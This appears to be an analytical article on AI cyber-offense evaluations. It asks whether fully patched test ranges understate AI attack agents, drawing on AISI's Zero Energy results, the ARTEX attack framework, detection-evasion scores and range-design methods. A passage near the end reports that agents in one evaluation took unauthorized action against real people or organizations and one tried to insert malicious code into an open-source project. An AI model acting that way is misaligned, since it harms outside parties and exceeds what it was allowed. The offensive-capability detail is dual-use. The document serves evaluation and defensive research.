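In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and an unrelated technical fault cut short its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. With 12 successes in 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 74%.

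Zero Energy is the best evidence so far about an AI agent on a reasonably well-patched network, but the network wasn't fully up to date. Its machines had patches from before September 2026, so they lacked at least the September and October updates when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The November update came out on the first day of testing.

The missing updates seem unlikely to explain the result. AISI ran the tests without internet access, so the models couldn't download exploits or compare the machines' files with Microsoft's newer ones. Anything they knew about flaws fixed in September or October would have had to come from their training. Help Net Security mentions no CVE in its account of the attacks. It reports that the models tested hypotheses about the services, built or repaired their own tools and drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography.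 AISI had not seen such behaviour on its earlier ranges.

Other features of the test made the attack easier. An error in the router's settings let the models send messages that appeared to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first taking over a machine on the outside. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects some stored login secrets, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. Nobody was watching for attacks or responding to them.

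AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), partly because the models' new behaviour suggests further abilities that the test didn't measure. A larger budget or a human guide might also have made the models faster. Neither could have raised the success rate, because the models succeeded in every completed attempt, but the rate might have been lower without the router error. AISI plans to fix the error and test models from starting points inside and outside the network.

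Irregular, a company that tests AI models for OpenAI, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but had no successful attacks on "fully hardened" ones. This is compatible with AISI's finding if those targets had the protections that Zero Energy lacked. They may also have been quite different kinds of system, in which case success in a Windows network would be little evidence of how a model would perform against them.

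Irregular also tested how well the models avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, a much smaller gap than in vulnerability research and exploitation, where Astra scored 100% and Sol 85%. Astra's advantage on Zero Energy might therefore be smaller on a monitored network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team. He still thinks it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own.

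### An AI-assisted intruder and patched targets

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGate is a brand of firewall that many companies also use for remote access. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) is based on files the attacker had left unprotected on a server, including plans written by AI and notes on individual victims.

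The attacker searched the internet for firewalls with exposed administration pages and tried common passwords on them. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, saw no sign that the attacker exploited any flaw in the firewalls. The settings stolen from the firewalls contained more passwords, which gave the attacker access to the internal networks. At several organizations, the attacker copied the complete database of account credentials.

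The attacker also tried known exploits on servers inside the networks and mostly failed. The notes list patched services, closed ports and flaws that didn't apply to the target's version of its operating system. In each case, one of the five conditions for a successful attack wasn't met. The attacker concluded that one victim's most important machines were "well-protected" and had no vulnerability to exploit.

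The notes are unusually useful because they include failures, but AWS doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown. The flaws AWS names have CVE numbers from 2019, 2023 and 2024. In the Qualys data for 2024, only about 5% of KEV instances were still open after a year, so it isn't surprising that exploits for such old flaws often failed.

The attacker's limited skill also explains part of the failure. AWS found that the attacker couldn't compile a custom exploit or work out why one had failed, and usually moved on to an easier victim. By May, the best models could do some of that work in *ExploitGym*. A better agent might have succeeded where the exploit was wrong for the machine. If the flaw had already been patched, a better exploit wouldn't have helped, but the agent could have looked for a new flaw, as the Astra models apparently did on Zero Energy.

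### ARTEX and the attacks of late 2026

Later attackers have used agents that do more of the work themselves. ARTEX is an open-source penetration testing program released in July 2026. A person gives it a target and an objective, and its agents divide the objective into tasks and carry them out with existing security tools. It needs an outside language model, and attackers mostly choose low-cost Chinese ones. According to an FBI notice reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, attackers have used ARTEX since at least August, and some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

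The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding systems that get less attention from security staff, such as supplier portals, employee tools and old services. Administrators are also likely to miss patches on these systems. But the agents also attack passwords and web applications, and the share of break-ins that used a flaw with a CVE number is unknown.

ARTEX doesn't seem to have changed what attackers exploit. CISA, which had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools by November, wrote that these tools change only the speed and number of attacks, not "the vulnerabilities they target", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Microsoft also found that ARTEX relies on existing tools and techniques, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports.

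Two published figures on attacks with ARTEX don't measure how often an exploit works, because either would include break-ins by any method. Both concern a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike followed and calls Vapor Panda. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*, the group attacked more than 200 organizations and compromised at least nine, or about 4%. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* says that it breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Those targets may be machines or accounts, many of which can belong to one organization, or one of the articles may be wrong.

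The other figure comes from an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a supplier of backup services. According to iAfrica, the attackers tried to reach more than 2,250 customer environments, and the security company Huntress found at least 162 of them (about 7%) compromised. But the attackers came through a supplier the customers trusted, so this figure has little to do with how well the customers patched.

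Records from the attackers' own software could give a better answer. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* reports that researchers at the company Check Point got into the databases of ten ARTEX installations that their operators had set up carelessly. If those databases include the failed attempts, Check Point could compare how often ARTEX succeeded on patched and unpatched targets.

Test agents from Anthropic and OpenAI also reached real systems during evaluations in 2026, but it is unclear whether any got in through a known flaw.

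### Results by patch state

The table orders the main results by how up to date the targets were, as far as this is known. The first three tests used single programs, so nobody was defending a network.

| Patch state | Model and date | What counted as success | Result | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable version installed on purpose | GPT-4, 2024 | Exploiting the flaw | 13 of 15 flaws, with CVE description | None |
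| Vulnerable version installed on purpose | GPT-4o in *CVE-Bench*, 2025 | Exploiting the flaw | Up to 25% of flaws, with description | None |
| Old version, with the patch available for comparison | Codex in *CyberBinGym*, November 2026 | Complete exploit | 20% of tasks | None |
| Web server missing a 2017 fix | Claude Sonnet 4.5, January 2026 | Copying data from the Equifax replica | 2 of 5 attempts | None |
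| Not given for The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026 | All 32 steps | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | None |
| Not given for The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May 2026 | All 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Patches from before September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Administrator's password hash | 12 of 12 attempts | Automated protection only |
| Patched services on live networks | Commercial AI services, early 2026 | Working exploit | Repeated failures, no count | Varied |

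AI agents had their highest success rate on the simulated network with the most recent patches. The models improved at the same time, so this result doesn't show that patches make no difference. GPT-6.2 Astra was several months newer than the models that attacked The Last Ones, and it might well have finished that range every time too.

Zero Energy shows how much the model matters. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models attacked the same network, and only the Astra models got through. None of these tests ran the same model on the same network with and without patches, so they don't show how much patching matters.

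The last two rows differ in the attackers' circumstances as well as the model. The Astra models had no safeguards, started with access to the internal network and could work on one target for many hours. The intruder in the AWS report had hundreds of possible victims and little reason to spend a day on a difficult one.

### Speed and cost

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on the Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, which would cost about $168 at OpenAI's public prices. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last beyond 2026.

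An outsider can't simply buy the same attack for $168, because OpenAI's public models have safeguards that AISI's versions lacked. These safeguards don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that such models are four to six months behind the best ones, and he expects them to match Astra's attacking skills during 2027. Attackers may not have to pay for the computing. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found one ARTEX operation that used stolen access keys to run its language models, which then searched for more keys.

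These times aren't comparable with time-to-exploit, because the 15.4 hours were counted from the start of the model's attack, and the model wasn't reacting to a newly published flaw. They are more useful for judging how long defenders have to respond once an attack begins. GPT-6 Astra's median attempt would fit within CISA's shortest patching deadline of three days, and the fastest ARTEX intrusions took less than half a working day.

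Low costs may also change which machines attackers examine. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because there were so few such attackers, while everyone else faced only simple automated scans. An agent can also search an organization's forgotten websites and old services, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). If he is right, the ten unpatched machines out of 400 in the earlier example are now more likely to be found. The FBI's description of ARTEX supports his argument, but nobody has measured whether neglected machines are attacked more often than before.

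## Whether fully patched test networks understate AI attackers

The case that fully patched ranges make AI attackers look too weak rests on four premises:

1. Real fleets contain machines open to known exploits.
2. AI agents can obtain those exploits and use them.
3. A fully patched range removes that way in.
4. Nothing else about the range makes the attack easier by as much.

If the first three premises hold, an agent would do better on the same range with some fixes missing. It might still do no better on a real network than on the range, because the range may be easier in other ways. The conclusion that it would do better on a real network also depends on the fourth premise, which is the weakest.

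### Old machines and the agents that attack them

Verizon's and Horizon3.ai's figures are good evidence that many real fleets contain machines vulnerable to known exploits. They don't show how many organizations have machines where such an exploit would give an attacker useful access, so it would be a guess to say that most do.

The best agents can use known exploits, though not reliably. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on eight simulated company networks. The most successful agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 31.7% of the tasks when given only the address of the entry point. It completed 46.3% when the researchers also gave it a map of the network, CVE numbers and other hints. The gain can't be attributed to the CVE numbers alone, because the hints also included insecure settings and the locations of leaked passwords. Even with this help,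 the agent failed at more than half of the tasks within the limits of 500 steps and two hours.

On one of these networks, GPT-5.5 attacked a server running ActiveMQ, the messaging software that organizations in Qualys's data were slow to patch. In one attempt it used Metasploit, a standard collection of ready-made exploits, and failed. In another it wrote its own exploit and took over the server. The server lacked the same patch both times, so the missing patch made a takeover possible but did not guarantee it.

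Internet access also affects whether an agent can obtain an exploit. AISI ran Zero Energy without it. In a different evaluation in July 2026, AISI let agents use the internet to download tools, according to its *Incident Report*. On an offline range, an agent has to recall an exploit from its training or write one, so leaving machines unpatched there would correct only part of the understatement.

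### Few published ranges are fully patched

A fully patched range removes most known exploits, but hardly any published results come from one. Liu and colleagues included known CVEs on purpose. Anthropic wrote that the attacks on its simulated networks "still relied on known vulnerabilities". AISI hasn't published the patch level of The Last Ones. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) said the institute's virtual machines let it run unpatched commercial software fairly safely, but didn't say which ranges include it.

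The argument fails for ranges built around old flaws, and tests on them may even make known exploits look more useful than they are. Zero Energy, the range closest to fully patched, was two or three monthly updates behind.

Full patching also leaves some routes open. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes an agent that took over a simulated technology company of about 20 machines. The paper lists the network's weaknesses as factory-set passwords, passwords reused across services and a setting that stored passwords in a recoverable form. No update would have fixed any of these. Real networks have such faults too. AISI found insecure settings in its own cloud systems when it searched them with AI models. An old machine improves an attacker's chances only where no easier route exists.

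### What makes a range easier than a real network

In April 2026, AISI wrote that its ranges differ from real environments in ways that "make them easier targets", chiefly because the ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools. A month later it described the ranges as "small, undefended enterprise networks". *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article on using AI for defence, makes a similar point about benchmarks in general, saying that synthetic environments give only "a limited understanding of real-world use".

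On an undefended test network, an agent can try every exploit it knows on every machine. On a monitored network, failed attempts raise alarms, and security products detect many public exploits. Liu and colleagues built some networks with defences. When antivirus software deleted an agent's malicious file, the agent could alter the file and regain access, but agents also repeatedly set off decoy systems. Known exploits would therefore probably be less useful on a defended network than tests on an undefended one suggest.

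Many ranges start the agent inside the network. Ghanem explained that AISI assumed this access because attackers have many ways of getting it. One way is through an unpatched firewall, and network equipment is the slowest to be patched. An agent that starts inside already has the access that an unpatched firewall would have given it, so patching the firewall on such a range understates AI attackers very little.

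Designers usually make sure a range can be completed, because a network nobody can break into can't be used to tell good agents from poor ones. After its July tests went wrong, AISI added checks that tasks are "solvable by the intended route". Some real organizations may have no such route, so results from a range may overstate an attacker's chances against them. This objection is weaker for Zero Energy, where the National Cyber Security Centre's reviewers found no complete path beforehand.

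**The density of flaws.** In the eight networks that Liu and colleagues built, 43 of the 156 machines (28%) were on an attack path and the rest were decoys. One network had 22 machines, six of them on the path. If an agent could reach all 22 and examined them in random order, it would find the first useful one after an average of

(22 + 1)/(6 + 1) = 3.3 machines

In a company with 2,000 machines and the same six useful ones, the average would be 2,001/7, or about 286. The true difference is probably smaller, because real agents don't search at random and a larger company probably has more than six useful machines. Ghanem also complained that existing ranges contained too few false leads, whereas attacking a real company involves a lot of exploration that finds nothing useful.

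The best hint of how much defences matter comes from two AISI ranges. In July 2026, OpenAI published AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts. It never finished Doing Life, which has antivirus software on every machine and outdated network protocols turned off, though it reached step 21 of 23 three times. A gap this large would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. OpenAI describes the two ranges as similar in overall difficulty, but they are different networks, so the extra protections may explain only part of the gap.

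No test has shown that missing patches make as large a difference. AISI also judged both networks "materially simpler and smaller in scale" than real ones. An undefended, fully patched range therefore understates AI attackers in some ways and overstates them in others, and nobody has measured either error well enough to say which is larger.

### Three quantities that patching affects differently

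How much a patched range understates an agent also depends on what the test is meant to measure.

A fully patched range is the right choice if the aim is to find the hardest task the agent can do. An old machine makes the network easier to attack, so a success would show less about the agent's ability.

Another aim is to estimate the agent's chance of success against an organization chosen at random. Here patch state matters directly. Let u be the share of organizations with at least one old machine that the agent could reach and usefully exploit. If the agent succeeds with probability p₀ where there is no such machine and p₁ where there is one, its overall chance is

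P = (1 − u) × p₀ + u × p₁

A test on a fully patched network measures only p₀, so it understates the agent's overall chance of success by u × (p₁ − p₀). This error is large only if old machines are common (u is high) and make the agent much more likely to succeed (p₁ − p₀ is large).

The last quantity is the cost per success, the average cost of an attempt divided by P. An old machine can lower the cost per success by making attempts shorter, more likely to succeed, or both.

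The table compares three hypothetical agents, assuming that 40% of organizations have a usable old machine. The strong agent succeeds in 95% of attempts without such a machine and 99% with one, while its cost per attempt falls from $170 to $50. The middling agent's success rate rises from 2% to 50%, and the weak agent's from 0% to 1%. For both of these agents, an attempt costs $20 with or without an old machine.

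| Agent | Success, all networks patched | Success, realistic mix | Cost per success, all patched | Cost per success, realistic mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 97% | $179 | $126 |
| Middling | 2% | 21% | $1,000 | $94 |
| Weak | 0% | 0.4% | No successes | $5,000 |

The patched test understates the middling agent's chance of success by a factor of ten and the strong agent's by only two percentage points. The weak agent gains little from unpatched machines because it can rarely use a known exploit even when one would work. Patch state matters most for an agent that can use published attacks but can't reliably find new ones.

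### Which agents gain access and which gain speed

GPT-5.6 Sol looks like a middling agent in this sense. It finished The Last Ones in most attempts but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. In OpenAI's tests on widely used, well-protected software, it found promising flaws but didn't produce a complete working exploit. On a network as well protected as Zero Energy, a machine with a published flaw might give Sol access it couldn't otherwise get.

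GPT-6 Astra depends less on old machines. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" with the right tools and access. If an agent already finishes a patched range in every attempt, adding old machines can't raise its success rate. It can only let the agent finish sooner or at lower cost, for example by using a published exploit instead of spending hours looking for a new flaw.

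On some networks, however, an old machine could give even Astra access it would otherwise lack. Irregular gave it 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86, which means Astra failed on 62%. An organization that exposed only systems like the ones Astra failed against might be safe from it until one of them went unpatched. Success in every attempt on Zero Energy is strong evidence about that network but much weaker evidence about patched networks in general.

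A faster attack can also be more likely to succeed when defenders are watching. Suppose they take an average of 20 hours to notice an intruder and are equally likely to do so in any hour. The chance of finishing an attack of t hours unnoticed is then e^(−t/20). It is 46% for an attack of 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, and 78% for one of five hours. A known exploit that saved ten hours would therefore raise the agent's success rate considerably, unless the exploit itself set off an alarm. On an undefended range, the same saving would only shorten the run.

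Weaker agents still matter even though better ones exist, because they are cheaper and easier to get. ARTEX's users mostly chose low-cost models. If patched test networks make such agents look harmless, the tests understate the threat from the attackers that ordinary companies are most likely to face.

### How to set a realistic patch state

Designers could keep an existing range and change only which fixes its machines have, using the published survival curves as a starting point. If 100 machines all had the affected product, then based on the 2025 curve, about 35 would still have the flaw 28 days after CISA listed it, and 9 would still have it after 364 days. If only 40 of the 100 had the product, the numbers would be 14 and about 4.

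The test network needs several CVEs of different ages, drawn at random from those that affect its products. If designers chose only famous CVEs with reliable public exploits, the test network would be far easier to break into than a real one, where many CVEs don't help an attacker get in.

For Windows, the draws for different flaws can't be independent, because updates are cumulative and a PC that lacks a year-old fix normally lacks the later ones too. A simple solution is to give each PC one random number between 0% and 100% and leave it open to every flaw for which the curve is above that number. For example, a PC that draws 15% is open to a flaw listed 91 days ago, where the curve is at 20.6%, but has the fix for one listed 182 days ago, where the curve is at 13.4%. In effect, its owner last updated it between three and six months ago.

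Unsupported machines have to be added separately, because the 2025 curve covers flaws listed up to October 2025, the month in which Windows 10 lost free support. The low end of the estimate from Lansweeper's July 2026 data is that 12% of Windows PCs ran Windows 10 without any source of fixes. The table applies the curve to the other 88 in a network of 100 PCs, for flaws that affect Windows 10 and that Microsoft patched after support ended:

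| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Open PCs, curve alone | Open PCs, with 12 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68 | 72 |
| 28 | 35 | 43 |
| 91 | 21 | 30 |
| 182 | 13 | 24 |
| 364 | 9 | 20 |

Including unsupported PCs barely changes the number of PCs open to a new flaw, but it more than doubles the number open to a year-old one. These figures are rough, because the 9% at the end of the curve is probably too high and the share of PCs on Windows 10 has probably fallen since July. Servers and network equipment should have separate, slower patching curves where there is enough data.

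The open machines also have to be clustered, which takes more than one version of the network. To match an average of 9 open machines in 100, a designer could build ten versions of a 100-machine network, leave 40 machines open in each of two versions, and spread ten open machines across the other eight. Qualys hasn't published how much organizations differ, so it would be sensible to try several degrees of clustering. As a rough check against Verizon's data, at least one machine should be open in about three-quarters of the cases in which an organization has a flaw, counting flaws of all ages. The share will be lower on small networks.

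Generating new ranges automatically has two practical problems, which favour changing an existing range instead. First, public reports on real attacks rarely give enough detail to copy the victim's software. According to *ARENA* (2026), the great majority of the programs named in these reports have no version number. Second, Ghanem warned that automatically generated networks lose the connections that make an attack coherent, such as a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is built.

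The test should include a local copy of public exploits, so agents can get them without open internet access. In AISI's July evaluation, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations in 10 of 122 runs, and one tried to get malicious code into an open-source project.

### No published comparison

The last step is to run the same agent on the patched network and on the sampled versions, with the same passwords, firewalls, defenders and time limit. No published evaluation appears to have done this. AISI's July evaluation had a similar form, using seven models to compare an existing range with a new one, but the incident report doesn't explain how the ranges differed or give the models' scores. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used the right design, but it tested the effect of adding defenders to otherwise unchanged networks, not the effect of patching.

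A good first test would be GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, where its failures leave plenty of room for improvement. Ten attempts on the existing network and one on each of ten sampled versions would be enough to detect a large effect. If Sol again failed every attempt on the existing network, it would need to succeed on at least five of the sampled versions to make chance an unlikely explanation. With five successes, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With one or two successes, the test would need more runs.
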